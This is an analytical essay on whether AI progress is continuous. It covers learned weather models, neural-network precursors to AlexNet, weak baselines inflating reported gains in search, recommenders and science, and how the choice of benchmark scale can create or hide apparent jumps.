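Physics-based weather models divide the atmosphere into a grid and calculate, step by step, how air, heat and moisture move between cells. They have improved unusually steadily, gaining about one day of skill per decade, so a six-day forecast is about as accurate as a five-day forecast was ten years earlier.

Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Google DeepMind's GraphCast, both published in 2023, instead learned from decades of past weather. Both were compared with the main physics model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), widely regarded as the world's best. Pangu-Weather forecast temperature, wind, humidity and pressure patterns up to a week ahead, and its forecasts were typically as accurate as those ECMWF's model made 10 to 15 hours closer to the event. At a rate of improvement of one day per decade, that lead equals four to six years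 of progress. GraphCast forecast up to ten days ahead and was more accurate than ECMWF's model on about 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time. Most of the exceptions were in the stratosphere.

These margins are partly due to the scoring rule. GraphCast was trained to minimise squared error and Pangu-Weather to minimise absolute error, and both measures favour a smooth forecast when the outcome is uncertain. A single run of a physics model keeps sharp detail, so if it puts a storm in slightly the wrong place, it is penalised both where it forecast the storm and where the storm struck. The average of many physics runs, each with slightly different starting conditions, is also smooth, so it is a fairer comparison at long lead times.

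Smoothing matters most for extremes. When storm Ciarán hit north-western Europe in November 2023, several learned models predicted its path well but underestimated its strongest winds. The learned models still depended on physics. They trained on past weather that ECMWF had reconstructed with a physics model, and their forecasts started from conditions that a physics-based system had estimated.

The published comparisons used past years that the networks had not trained on, which is a weaker safeguard than CASP's sealed answers. Daily forecasting is a blind test, because nobody knows the answers yet. In February 2025, ECMWF began running its own learned model, AIFS, operationally alongside its physics model. In July it added a version that produces many possible forecasts. ECMWF reported gains of up to 20% over the physics model on some measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones,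 even though AIFS used a coarser grid.

The change in 2023 is consistent with a one-time gain of about half a day of forecast skill. The trend is one day of skill per decade, so a few years of learned forecasts are not enough to show whether the rate of improvement has changed.

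## Were neural networks already winning on small benchmarks?

By mid-2012, neural networks held records for recognising handwritten digits, traffic signs, small colour photographs and speech sounds in sentences read aloud. Often the previous record belonged to another learned method, which makes these scores weaker evidence that learned methods beat engineered ones. In July 2012, a network beat the best published engineered system on ImageNet photographs by a modest margin, which was the closest forerunner of AlexNet's contest win.

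The table gives error rates for the main results. Learned rivals include methods that learn their features without a deep network. A blank means the published comparisons include no rival of that kind.

| Date | Benchmark | Network | Engineered rival | Learned rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | TIMIT, speech sounds | 23.0% | 24.4% | 26.1% |
| March 2010 | MNIST, handwritten digits | 0.35% | 0.63% | 0.39% |
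| August 2010 | CIFAR-10, small photographs | 21.1% | | 25.5% |
| January 2011 | CIFAR-10 | 19.5% | | 20.4% |
| January 2011 | NORB, images of toys | 2.53% | | 2.87% |
| 2011 | German traffic signs | 0.54% | 3.86% | 1.69% |
| February 2012 | CIFAR-10 | 11.2% | About 20% | 18.5% |
| February 2012 | Handwritten Chinese characters | 6.5% | 10.0% | |
| July 2012 | ImageNet 2010 images, one guess | 42.4% | 45.7% | |

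### Digits and traffic signs

Many of the image results came from IDSIA, a Swiss research institute. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, trained a plain network with up to 12 million weights on a graphics card. They applied new distortions to the 60,000 training digits before each pass, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice. It misclassified 35 of the 10,000 test digits.

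The previous records, 0.40% in 2003 and 0.39% in 2006, also came from neural networks. The new record misread only four or five fewer digits, a difference that could be due to chance. The online benchmark list *databases for AI* gives 0.63% for an engineered method from 2002, which compared hand-designed descriptions of each digit's shape. Other engineered methods may have done better. People misread about 0.2% of the digits, so MNIST had little room left to separate good methods from very good ones.

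A 2011 contest to classify 43 kinds of German traffic sign allows a clearer comparison. *Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp et al., 2012) reports that IDSIA's committee of convolutional networks got 0.54% of the test images wrong. The best engineered entry got 3.86% wrong, about seven times as many. It used HOG features, which count the directions of edges in small regions of an image, and combined the votes of 500 decision trees. Human volunteers got 1.16% wrong on average, and the most accurate got 0.78% wrong.

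The engineered entry used features that the organisers had calculated in advance and offered to every team in three versions, so it was not a matched baseline. With a simple linear classifier, the worst version gave 7.66% error and the best gave 4.32%, so further work on the features might have closed part of the gap.

The qualifying round was also much closer than the final. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), a survey by Jürgen Schmidhuber, one of the committee's creators, gives error rates of 1.02% for IDSIA and 1.03% for the runner-up, another convolutional network. In that round, IDSIA's committee included some networks that took HOG features as input. For the final, the team replaced these with more networks trained on pixels.

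### CIFAR-10, NORB and Chinese characters

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 pixels square, of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. The record changed hands several times. In August 2010, *Convolutional Deep Belief Networks on CIFAR-10* (Krizhevsky) reported 21.1% error, against 25.5% for a sparse-coding method. Krizhevsky first trained the network on 1.6 million unlabelled images, which included 13.2% of the CIFAR-10 images.

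By the end of the year, a method with a single layer of learned features had reached 20.4% error. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues retook the record in January with 19.5% (*High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification*, 2011), and another single-layer method then reached 18.5%. In February 2012, Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber reported 11.2% (*Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, 2012). That was 39% fewer errors than the 18.5% result, a slightly larger relative reduction than AlexNet's.

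The new result may not have been a jump when measured in years of prior progress. The record had fallen from 25.5% in mid-2010 to 18.5% in 2011, a drop of 7 points in about a year, and another such drop would have brought it to 11.5% in 2012. If the trend starts from the 20.4% record of late 2010, the yearly gain is 1.9 points and the new result is 2.8 years ahead of the trend.

The comparison also favoured the network, which averaged eight separately trained copies and learned from shifted, rotated and resized versions of the photographs. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012), which introduced dropout, reports a fairer figure: an error rate of 15.6% for a single network trained on unaltered photographs. The best published result under the same restriction was 18.5%, so the network made 16% fewer errors.

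NORB contains images of 50 toys on cluttered backgrounds. The 2012 IDSIA paper reports cutting the error from 5.00% to 2.70%, a relative reduction of 46%. But the group's January 2011 paper had already reported an average error of 2.53% and credited another team's network with 2.87%. The 2012 paper may omit these results because both networks used hand-designed filters to pick out edges or contrast. Without the filters, the 2011 network's average error was 4.71%.

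Chinese handwriting was the closest of these tasks to ImageNet in size, with 3,755 characters and about 939,000 training images. Every earlier system on this dataset had extracted features from the images before classifying them. The network learned directly from pixels and cut the error by 35%, from 10.0% to 6.5%. On a second version of the task, which supplied the path of the pen, it removed 26% of the errors. The network thus beat engineered methods on a dataset with nearly as many training images as ImageNet, although isolated characters lack the varied backgrounds and lighting of photographs.

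### The July 2012 ImageNet result

The dropout paper also contains an ImageNet result that predates the 2012 contest by a few months. Each system had one guess per image on the 2010 test set. A network trained without dropout had an error of 48.6%, worse than the 45.7% of the best published Fisher-vector system. That network left out two large layers because they made it memorise its training images. Dropout made those layers usable, and the error fell to 42.4%.

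The new network, made public in July, made 7% fewer errors than the Fisher-vector system. AlexNet later reached an error rate of 37.5% on the same images, 8.2 points lower than Fisher vectors. The July network had already achieved 3.3 points of that improvement. It was about 1.4 years ahead of the earlier trend, and AlexNet was about 4.9 years ahead.

Some of the later improvement came from ordinary refinements. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a network spread over two graphics processors had a single-guess error 1.7 percentage points lower than one with half as many filters on a single processor. Randomly changing the colours of the training images lowered the error by more than one further point. The July network used one processor and did not alter the colours. These tests started from different networks, so their gains may not add up exactly, but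 they suggest how the initially narrow lead widened within months.

### Speech sounds and spoken searches

TIMIT is a collection of sentences read aloud by 630 Americans. A recogniser must list the sounds in each sentence, and researchers calculate its error rate as they do WER, but count sounds instead of words. In 2009, *Deep Belief Networks for phone recognition*, by Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton, reported an error rate of 23.0% for a deep network. The network made 6% fewer errors than the best earlier method the paper listed (24.4%) and 16% fewer than a conventional hidden Markov model (27.3%).

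Neural networks had been competitive on this task before. The same list gives an error of 26.1% for an older recurrent network, which carries information from each slice of a recording to the next. Mohamed and colleagues mention in a footnote that another group's neural system reached 21.5% in 2006, but on a larger test set with different categories of sound. The record on the standard test, which used only 24 speakers, may therefore exaggerate how much the field had advanced. By July 2012, dropout had reduced the error to 19.7%, a record for systems that did not use information about the speaker.

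Deep networks moved from small to large speech tasks in about two years. They first made 16% fewer errors than Gaussian mixtures on spoken business searches, using 24 hours of training speech and 761 sound states. Seide and colleagues then trained a network on 309 hours of speech with 9,304 states, and it made about a third fewer errors on phone calls. The same network made 26% fewer errors on voicemails and 28% fewer on teleconferences, although its training speech included neither. The tasks and baselines differed, so more data may not explain the larger gain, but the advantage persisted on a harder problem.

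The shallower hybrids of the 1990s had not made this step, so good results from a small network did not guarantee that networks would replace the engineered method.

### Language models inside translation systems

The evidence from translation was much weaker in 2012, because neural networks had mostly served as parts of engineered systems. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published an influential neural language model in 2003. Older models counted short word sequences, so a model trained on "the train was late" learned almost nothing from it about "the tram was late". A neural language model gives each word a learned list of numbers. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists, so the model can apply what it learns about "train" to "tram".

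Developers could add such a model to a phrase-based system as one more score for judging candidate translations. This improved some translations, but the phrase table still supplied the candidates, and the benchmark result still counted as phrase-based. Nobody could infer from it that networks would soon translate whole sentences without a phrase table, as the first competitive systems of that kind did two years later.

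### What could an observer have inferred in mid-2012?

Someone forecasting the ImageNet contest in July 2012 could have started with the smaller image benchmarks. The 2012 IDSIA paper reports relative improvements over the best rival of 26%, 35%, 39%, 41%, 46% and 72% on six tests, with a median of 40%. AlexNet's error rate in the contest was 36% below the previous record, so a forecast based on that median would have been close.

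The dropout paper suggested a much smaller gain. It reported a 7% reduction in error on ImageNet photographs, a more relevant test than digits or road signs. AlexNet later reduced error on those photographs by 18%, also when allowed one guess per image. The most relevant result therefore gave too low a forecast, while the smaller benchmarks gave a forecast that was too high for one guess and about right for five.

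There were good reasons to distrust the higher forecast. The researchers had chosen which benchmarks to report, and the NORB example shows that a gain could look larger depending on which rival method they compared against. Several techniques had also worked on one small benchmark and failed on another. Contrast filters nearly halved the error on NORB but raised it slightly on CIFAR-10, from 20.3% to 21.4%. Pretraining was central to the 2009 speech result and to Krizhevsky's 2010 network, but IDSIA set its records without it, and it made little difference to Microsoft's seven-layer network in 2011. An observer who correctly expected deep networks to succeed could therefore still have misjudged which techniques made them work.

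Small benchmarks could also understate a technique's benefit. Dropout lowered the error by 1 point on CIFAR-10 and by 6 points on ImageNet, where the network was much larger and more prone to memorising its training images.

Many vision researchers doubted that neural networks would cope with natural photographs. In a prologue to a later reprint of their paper, AlexNet's creators recall that a leading conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun's group because it used neural networks and so offered no insight into how to design a vision system. They write that most researchers in the field believed people had to design such systems carefully by hand. They wrote this after their own approach had succeeded, so the account may be one-sided, but the doubt had some basis. Networks had disappointed their supporters in the 1980s, when computers were too slow and labelled data too scarce to train deep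 ones well.

Geoffrey Hinton also raised the question of whether networks that succeeded on handwritten digits would work on colour photographs, in *Convolutional nets for object recognition*, a lecture from his 2012 course. Real scenes have lighting changes and mixtures of objects that digits don't. He thought a network would probably need some built-in knowledge of images, because learning everything from extra examples would take too much computing power.

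IDSIA's researchers were more confident. In 2010 they argued that their approach held "great promise" for other visual tasks, and that faster hardware might matter more than better algorithms. In January 2011 they wrote that convolutional networks seemed to be the best image recognisers that learn from data, given enough labelled examples, and ImageNet had over a million. A well-informed observer in July 2012 could reasonably have expected a network to compete for first place, but had little basis for predicting a lead of almost 10 points. Speech was easier to forecast because the gain on phone calls was already a year old. Almost any confident forecast about translation would have been a guess.

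### Do precursors make progress continuous?

People who expect steady progress in AI often point to precursors like these. In their view, a method that improves quickly usually starts out worse than the established one. It catches up over several years and overtakes the older method when the two are about equal, so the record starts to rise faster but does not jump. Cars are a common example, because people built many poor ones before cars replaced horses.

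Others draw the opposite lesson from cars. Early cars had little effect on transport, and people who had invested in horses could safely ignore them, but that changed suddenly. On this view, weak forerunners followed by a rapid takeover count as a discontinuity. A method that performs badly also attracts little money and few researchers, so many easy improvements are left undone. Once it becomes competitive and people switch to it, those improvements can come quickly.

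The two sides are partly measuring different things. The size of a jump on a benchmark depends only on earlier scores on that benchmark, so whether neural networks could already read digits doesn't affect how far AlexNet was ahead of the ImageNet trend. Precursors do matter for judging whether people who followed the new method could have seen the change coming.

On ImageNet, the networks' results fit the steady account in one respect. Their error fell from 48.6% to 42.4% to 37.5%, starting behind Fisher vectors and then passing them. But the first two results became public in the same paper, only months before the contest, so most researchers had little time to notice. Progress that was gradual inside the laboratory could therefore have seemed sudden to everyone else.

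Neural networks were competitive for longer on CIFAR-10, where they traded the lead with single-layer methods for more than a year. Gains came about one point at a time until the record error rate fell by 7 points at once. Supporters of the steady account can cite the long contest, though the final drop favors their critics.

Precursors are also easy to find in hindsight. The networks of the 1980s and the speech hybrids of the 1990s look like early signs of a takeover only because later networks succeeded. Precursors would support the steady account only if they helped predict when a takeover would happen, and their lead times varied widely. The TIMIT result came two years before the Switchboard result, and Krizhevsky's CIFAR-10 record came two years before AlexNet. But networks had set a record on MNIST nine years before AlexNet, and the 2003 language model came eleven years before competitive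 neural translation.

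## When does an apparent leap come from a weak baseline?

A new method can seem to leap ahead because the baseline was old, badly tuned or trained on less data. In search, recommendation and some areas of science, researchers who improved the baselines found that many reported gains shrank or disappeared. A weak baseline inflates the reported gain, but it does not inflate the gain over the best earlier result unless the method behind that result was poorly tuned too. The problem therefore affects comparisons within a single paper more than results from an open contest.

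### How equal methods can produce a gap

Most systems have settings that training does not adjust, such as the size of a network or how strongly each example changes it. Researchers choose them by training the system several times with different values and keeping the best version. The more versions they try, the better the best one is likely to be.

Suppose two methods are equally good, and their single-trial results follow the same normal distribution. The table shows how far above the mean the best trial will be, on average.

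| Number of trials | Expected best result, in standard deviations above average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 50 | 2.25 |
| 500 | 3.04 |

Suppose two methods are equally good, but the new one gets 50 trials and the old one gets 5. The new method's best result will beat the old method's by about 1.1 standard deviations on average. It will win ten times out of eleven, because each of the 55 trials is equally likely to be the best and 50 of them belong to the new method. If the average error rate is 25% and the standard deviation is 2 points, the expected best results are 20.5% for the new method and 22.7% for the old one. A paper could then truthfully report that its new method made about a tenth fewer errors than the old one.

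Further tuning brings smaller returns. The best of 500 trials beats the best of 50 by only 0.8 standard deviations, so a baseline that has had 50 trials is much harder to beat by tuning alone. Part of the advantage may be real, since good settings make a better system, but it is a mistake to credit the method for it. Any part that came from luck on the test data will disappear on new data.

Uneven tuning usually favours the new method because its inventors adjust it throughout development and have little reason to work as hard on the baseline. Lin (2018) points out in *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines* that a carefully tuned baseline only makes the new method's win smaller. He suspects confirmation bias rather than misconduct.

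Running someone else's method well is also hard. Lin mentions four search programs that supposedly all used the same ranking formula but differed substantially in quality because of small choices, such as how they split text into words. *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* (2019) adds that reproducing published numbers by rerunning the code does not show that the original set-up was good. Researchers may search too narrow a range of values or leave out settings that matter.

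Unequal training data can also make a gain look larger than it is. The 11-point lead often quoted for AlexNet, for example, came from an entry trained with extra images. Selective reporting can have the same effect. If two equal methods each have an even chance of winning on any dataset, a researcher who tries five datasets has an 81% chance of seeing the new method win on at least two. A paper that reports only those two will make the new method look consistently better.

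### Search engines that did not improve

Search researchers were using weak baselines long before neural networks became popular. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) runs contests and publishes the documents, queries and judgements of which documents are relevant, so researchers can keep testing new systems on the same material. The usual score is average precision. For each relevant document in a ranked list, researchers calculate what share of the documents down to and including that one are relevant, then average these shares. A score of 1 means that every relevant document ranked above every irrelevant one.

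For *Relative Significance is Insufficient* (2009), Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues collected TREC scores from 108 papers published at two leading conferences between 1998 and 2008. Many claimed significant improvements, but the scores showed no upward trend on the standard search tasks. On one collection, a free search program released in 2005 scored 0.248, better than all but four of the results published after its release. In a longer paper, Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009) reported that the baselines often scored below the median entry in the original TREC contest.

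The stagnation was probably less complete than those plots suggest. Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues (2016) noticed in *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines* that the plots mixed short queries with long descriptions of what the user wanted, and that the contest's best scores commonly came from the long descriptions. When they counted only short queries, some published systems beat the best contest score, and on two of the collections most did.

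Kharazmi and colleagues also tested whether a gain over a weak system predicts a gain over a strong one. They applied six techniques for diversifying search results to 71 TREC entries of varying quality. A significant improvement to a weak entry did not reliably predict a similar improvement to a strong one, and some techniques made strong entries worse. One likely reason is that a strong system already uses the information that a new technique adds.

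In December 2018, Lin criticized research on neural search. He examined two recent papers that reported results on Robust04, a TREC collection of news articles with about 250 queries. For comparison, he tuned an older method called RM3. It runs a keyword search, assumes the top results are relevant, adds some of their words to the query and searches again.

| | Best older method in the paper | Paper's neural system | Lin's tuned RM3 |
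|---|---|---|---|
| First paper | 0.287 | 0.297 | 0.297 |
| Second paper | 0.250 | 0.272 | 0.299 |

The first paper used a well-tuned basic keyword search, but it built RM3 on a slightly weaker ranking formula than Lin did. This difference was enough to account for its system's lead in average precision. The second paper compared its system only with simple keyword searches. Its main experiments used another collection, so Robust04 was a side test.

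Two papers might not be representative, so Lin and others followed up with a survey. *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2019) found 109 papers with usable Robust04 scores, 18 of them on neural methods.

| | All 109 papers | 18 neural papers |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline below the median 2004 contest entry | 33% | 44% |
| Best result below the median 2004 contest entry | 23% | 22% |
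| Best result below RM3 with default settings | 60% | 67% |

Only six papers beat the best 2004 entry, which scored 0.333. The highest score, 0.369, came from a non-neural system in 2009. Some papers had goals other than accuracy, such as speed. Even so, neural papers that reported gains over their own baselines had not beaten the 2009 record.

Yang and colleagues then used five neural models to reorder the results of a tuned RM3 system, which scored 0.303 by itself. Four of the models changed the score by less than 0.004. The fifth, DRMM, raised it by a statistically significant 0.012. In its original paper, DRMM had gained 0.024 over a baseline of 0.255, so its gain over the stronger baseline was about half as large. The test used only one software package's versions of the models, which had little training data.

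### Word vectors and language models

Word vectors are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. Older methods built them by counting which words occur near each other, while newer ones trained a small network to predict neighbouring words. Baroni, Dinu and Kruszewski (2014), in *Don't count, predict!*, compared the two approaches on many tasks and found that prediction won decisively. They tried many settings for both, so the counting methods had been tuned too.

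Levy, Goldberg and Dagan (2015), in *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings*, traced much of the difference between prediction and counting methods to design choices introduced with the prediction methods. One reduces the bias towards rare neighbouring words. Nobody had treated these choices as settings of the counting methods, but most could be applied there too. With these changes, neither approach had a general advantage. Even an extensive search can therefore produce a weak baseline if it leaves out the settings that matter most.

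A learned method can also be a weak baseline for another learned method. By 2017 several new network designs had scored a lower perplexity than the LSTM, a 1997 design, on the Penn Treebank, a small collection of text. Perplexity is a standard score for language models, and lower is better. A perplexity of 60 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 60 equally likely words.

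*On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) tuned the LSTM and two of its successors with the same automatic program. The table compares models with 24 to 28 million parameters.

| Design | Published perplexity | After equal tuning | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 10.7 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 | 3.2 |
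| Network designed by an automatic search | 64.0 | 59.7 | 4.3 |

The LSTM went from last place to first. Melis and colleagues estimated that differences of at least 1 point were too large to be due to chance, so the LSTM's 1.4-point lead was probably real, though small. They think the highway network improved less because its inventors had already tuned it more thoroughly.

Even the right settings for one dataset can be poor for another. An LSTM with the settings chosen for the Penn Treebank had a perplexity of 76.3 on a second dataset. Tuning it on that dataset reduced its perplexity to 65.9, a larger improvement than most papers were reporting for new designs.

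The retuned LSTM also set a record on the Penn Treebank, where the previous best was 62.4 from a model more than twice its size. Retuning a neglected older method can therefore improve the record noticeably. On a third benchmark the LSTM did not quite match the best published result, probably because Melis and colleagues trained it for only about a tenth as long.

Some baselines are weak because researchers lacked the computing budget to tune them carefully. The program needed about 1,500 trials to find its best settings for one LSTM, and Melis and colleagues warn that equally careful tuning would take far more computation in translation, where datasets are much larger.

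### Recommendations that lost to a popularity list

Recommender systems suggest films, articles or products based on what people chose before. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) found 18 relevant papers on neural recommendation methods in the proceedings of four leading conferences from 2015 to 2018. They could reproduce only seven, because the others lacked working code or usable data.

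They compared the seven neural methods with simple ones, most of which recommend items liked by similar users or items similar to those a user already liked. They tuned each simple method over 35 trials. The neural methods generally kept the settings their inventors had chosen for the same datasets, so they were not at an obvious disadvantage. Simple methods often beat six of the seven neural methods.

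One of the six was a network that its inventors had tested on three datasets. On two of them, at least two simple methods did better on every measure. On the third, the best method just recommended the most popular items to everyone. It placed the item a user had chosen among its first five suggestions 54% of the time, compared with 42% for the network. The original paper had not included this baseline.

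Faulty tests also contributed to apparent leaps. In two papers, researchers used the test results to decide when to stop training, which gives a system an unfair advantage. A third method, SpectralCF, found 50% more of the relevant films than the best simple method when Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues used the published division into training and test data. But popular films were much more common in that test set than they would be in a random division. When they divided the data randomly, as the SpectralCF paper described, SpectralCF found 18% of the relevant films in its first 20 suggestions, while the best simple method found 29%. Even the popularity list did about as well as SpectralCF.

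Papers can reuse weak baselines from earlier papers. A 2017 method called neural collaborative filtering became a common baseline for later neural systems. On one film dataset it beat the simplest methods, placing the right film in the top five 55% of the time, compared with 49% for those methods. But a linear method from 2011 reached 56%, so a later network could beat the neural baseline and still be no better than the older linear method.

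The seventh network was an exception, beating the simple methods by 10% to 20% in every test. But its lead over the 2011 linear method was at most 5%, and on one measure the two were about equal, so the real advance was much smaller than it appeared against the simple methods. A larger follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), reproduced 12 neural methods and found that simple methods could beat 11 of them.

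### Recent claims in science and language models

The partial differential equations that describe how fluids move can take a long time to solve on a computer. A learned model can give an approximate answer quickly, but a conventional solver can also run faster on a coarser grid, with a larger error. A fair comparison therefore needs equal accuracy and an efficient conventional solver. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed 76 articles that claimed to outperform a standard method on such equations and judged that 60 of them (79%) had used a weak baseline.

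McGreivy and Hakim also found evidence that researchers often leave out unfavourable results and that studies with disappointing results are less likely to be published. Both biases make the methods look better than they are. The remaining 16 articles had stronger baselines, so the review does not imply that learned methods never help.

Gene-perturbation experiments switch one or two genes off or on and measure how the activity of other genes changes. Several teams have trained large networks, called "foundation models", on data from many cells to predict these changes. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five of these models and two other deep learning models against deliberately simple methods, and none of the seven did better.

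*Systema* found that two simple baselines performed about as well as three leading models across ten datasets. For every new gene, one baseline predicts the average gene activity of all the altered cells in the training data. For a pair of genes, the other averages the results of altering each one separately. If a constant prediction does that well, the score probably depends mainly on changes that most alterations have in common.

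A different metric could therefore change the result. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review of the field, also reports that many studies favour the simple baselines, but that several newer ones have found metrics on which the foundation models do better. It describes the question as open.

Similar doubts arose about reinforcement learning, which improves a language model by rewarding good answers. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025), in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, examined seven popular papers. In most of them, the reported score before training was well below what other evaluations had found for the same model. Some models scored lower after training than the original model did when properly tested.

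In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert and colleagues re-evaluated a wider set of models under standard conditions and found that many reinforcement-learning gains were much smaller than reported. Scores depended on the random seed, the wording of the prompt and the hardware. One popular mathematics test had only 30 questions, so each correct answer was worth 3.3 points. These criticisms apply to particular papers, mostly on small models, and not to reinforcement learning in general.

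### Why Jimmy Lin changed his mind

A month after Lin's criticism appeared, neural search made a large and lasting gain. It came from BERT, a network that Google had trained on a large amount of text and released in late 2018. Other researchers could adapt it to a new task with relatively little extra training.

The first test of BERT in search used MS MARCO, a benchmark in which systems rank passages from web pages as answers to real questions. A system scores 1 on a question if a relevant passage comes first, 0.5 if the first relevant one is second, a third if it is third, and so on, or zero if none is in the top ten. Lin, Nogueira and Yates (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking*, give the average scores on the public leaderboard:

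| System | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | | 0.165 |
| Best system before BERT | 2 January 2019 | 0.281 |
| BERT | 7 January 2019 | 0.359 |

BERT's score was 28% higher than a record set five days earlier. That record belonged to the best system on the leaderboard, not one chosen to make BERT look good. At least two other teams confirmed the result within weeks. In TREC's 2019 evaluation, BERT-based systems from several teams did substantially better than earlier kinds of neural system. However, the comparison did not control for training data, because BERT had already learned from so much other text.

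BERT also helped on Robust04, where most earlier networks had failed. *Deeper Text Understanding for IR with Contextual Neural Language Modeling* (2019) reports a lead of about 10% over its baselines on short queries and 20% on queries written as full sentences. The survey by Yang and colleagues provides a stronger comparison, using a measure that gives the most weight to results near the top of the list. They report 0.451 for their tuned RM3 system and 0.538 for CEDR, a new system that used BERT. CEDR therefore led the kind of baseline Lin had demanded by 19%, although the two tests may not have divided the queries in the same way.

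On Robust04, the best neural system in the survey had an average precision of 0.328, well above tuned RM3, a strong baseline, but still below the 2009 record of 0.369. Early in 2019, neural search had therefore not yet achieved the best average precision on Robust04, although it had made a record-breaking gain on MS MARCO.

In *The neural hype, justified!* (SIGIR Forum, December 2019), Lin withdrew his earlier doubt that neural search worked without the huge records of user behaviour that only large companies have. But his findings about the older networks still held. In 2020 he and others tested a larger set of them with different software and again found that most could not beat a good keyword search on Robust04.

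The episode shows the limits of what a forecaster can learn from weak baselines. Lin was right that several years of reported gains had added little, but forecasters could not have told from that slow progress that a much better method was about to arrive.

### Telling the two kinds of gain apart

The cases suggest some checks for a claimed leap:

- **Look up the record.** Most of the neural papers on Robust04 would have seemed unremarkable beside the best 2004 entry. BERT's first result was a comparison with the top of a leaderboard.
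- **Tune the old method on the same data, with a similar budget.** For recommender systems, *Where Do We Go From Here?* (2022) advises at least 40 trials with a search program that uses earlier results to choose the next settings. In the example of two equal methods, the best of 40 random trials would trail the best of 50 by less than 0.1 standard deviations. Large networks may need many more trials.
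- **Include the best method of each type.** Neural recommenders seemed to progress partly because researchers compared them with other neural recommenders.
- **Add the new technique to a strong system.** DRMM kept half of its gain when Yang and colleagues did this, and the other four models gained almost nothing.
- **See whether other teams get the same result, preferably on test data with secret answers.** SpectralCF's lead vanished under a new division of the data, while several teams repeated BERT's success.

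Open contests meet several of these conditions automatically, because each method's own supporters tune it and the organisers score everyone on the same test. AlexNet's win therefore owes little to a weak baseline, although later work on Fisher vectors narrowed the gap. The 2011 speech result needs a larger correction, because the network's gain over a fully adapted engineered system was much smaller than its gain over a basic one.

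Poor tuning can also hide a learned method's strengths. In translation with little training data, neural systems seemed far worse than phrase-based ones until researchers chose settings suited to small datasets. Someone following the published scores could have mistaken that correction for a sudden advance.

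## Can the choice of scale create or hide a jump?

The choice of scale can create or hide a jump. If a benchmark counts only perfect answers, steady progress on the parts of a task can look like a jump equal to more than ten years of progress, while a large early improvement may not show up. Researchers need a scale on which equal steps represent equal gains in ability to measure the size of a jump or tell whether progress sped up. Nobody has yet shown that any general measure of AI ability has this property.

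### Equal steps in a score

On an interval scale, equal differences in the numbers represent equal differences in the thing measured. Temperature in Celsius is an interval scale, because going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same rise as going from 80 to 90. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like finishing places in a race. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that benchmark scores are little more than ordinal as measures of ability, even though they are exact counts of correct answers. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but it makes no sense to call them 50% better.

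The spacing of the scores depends on which questions the designers chose. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an online essay, uses the example of FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems. A 20-point rise means that a model solved 60 more of them. The model may have improved at mathematics in general, or it may have gained one skill that let it solve 60 similar problems. Scores also rise steeply when the questions are nearly equal in difficulty. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that such a test is very sensitive, but only over a narrow range of ability.

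Converting the scores to another scale changes the spacing between them again. The table compares three gains of one percentage point. The odds are the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones, and the log odds (in base 2) rise by one each time the odds double.

| Fall in error | Points gained | Halvings of the error | Doublings of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% to 98% | 1 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
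| 50% to 49% | 1 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 2% to 1% | 1 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

The last gain is 34 times as large as the middle one when measured by the logarithm of the error, and 18 times as large when measured by log odds. The first gain is as large as the last when measured by log odds.

Suppose a system's odds of being right start at 1 to 64 and double every year. Its score rises by 1.5 percentage points in the first year, 17 in the sixth and 1.5 in the twelfth. A plot of the score would speed up and then level off, even though the odds doubled every year. The effect is smaller when scores cover a short range. AlexNet was three to six years ahead of its trend on the scales used earlier, and 3.7 years ahead on a log-odds scale.

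### An answer that needs ten correct steps

Many tests give no credit for a partly correct answer. If an answer needs ten correct steps, and each step has the same independent chance of being right, then:

share of answers fully correct = (share of steps correct)^10

In this invented example, the error on each step halves every year:

| Year | Steps correct | Answers fully correct |
|---|---|---|
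| 1 | 20% | 0.00001% |
| 2 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 80% | 11% |
| 4 | 90% | 35% |
| 5 | 95% | 60% |

The result of AI Impacts' formula for year 3 depends on the measure. The system is 16 years ahead of the trend on full answers, well past the ten-year threshold, but exactly on trend on the logarithm of the step error. On the share of correct steps, it is half a year behind, because the rise from 20% to 60% made the trend so steep.

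That early rise shows how a scale can hide a gain. The share of correct steps tripled in year 2, but on a test of 100 questions the system would more likely than not have got every answer wrong.

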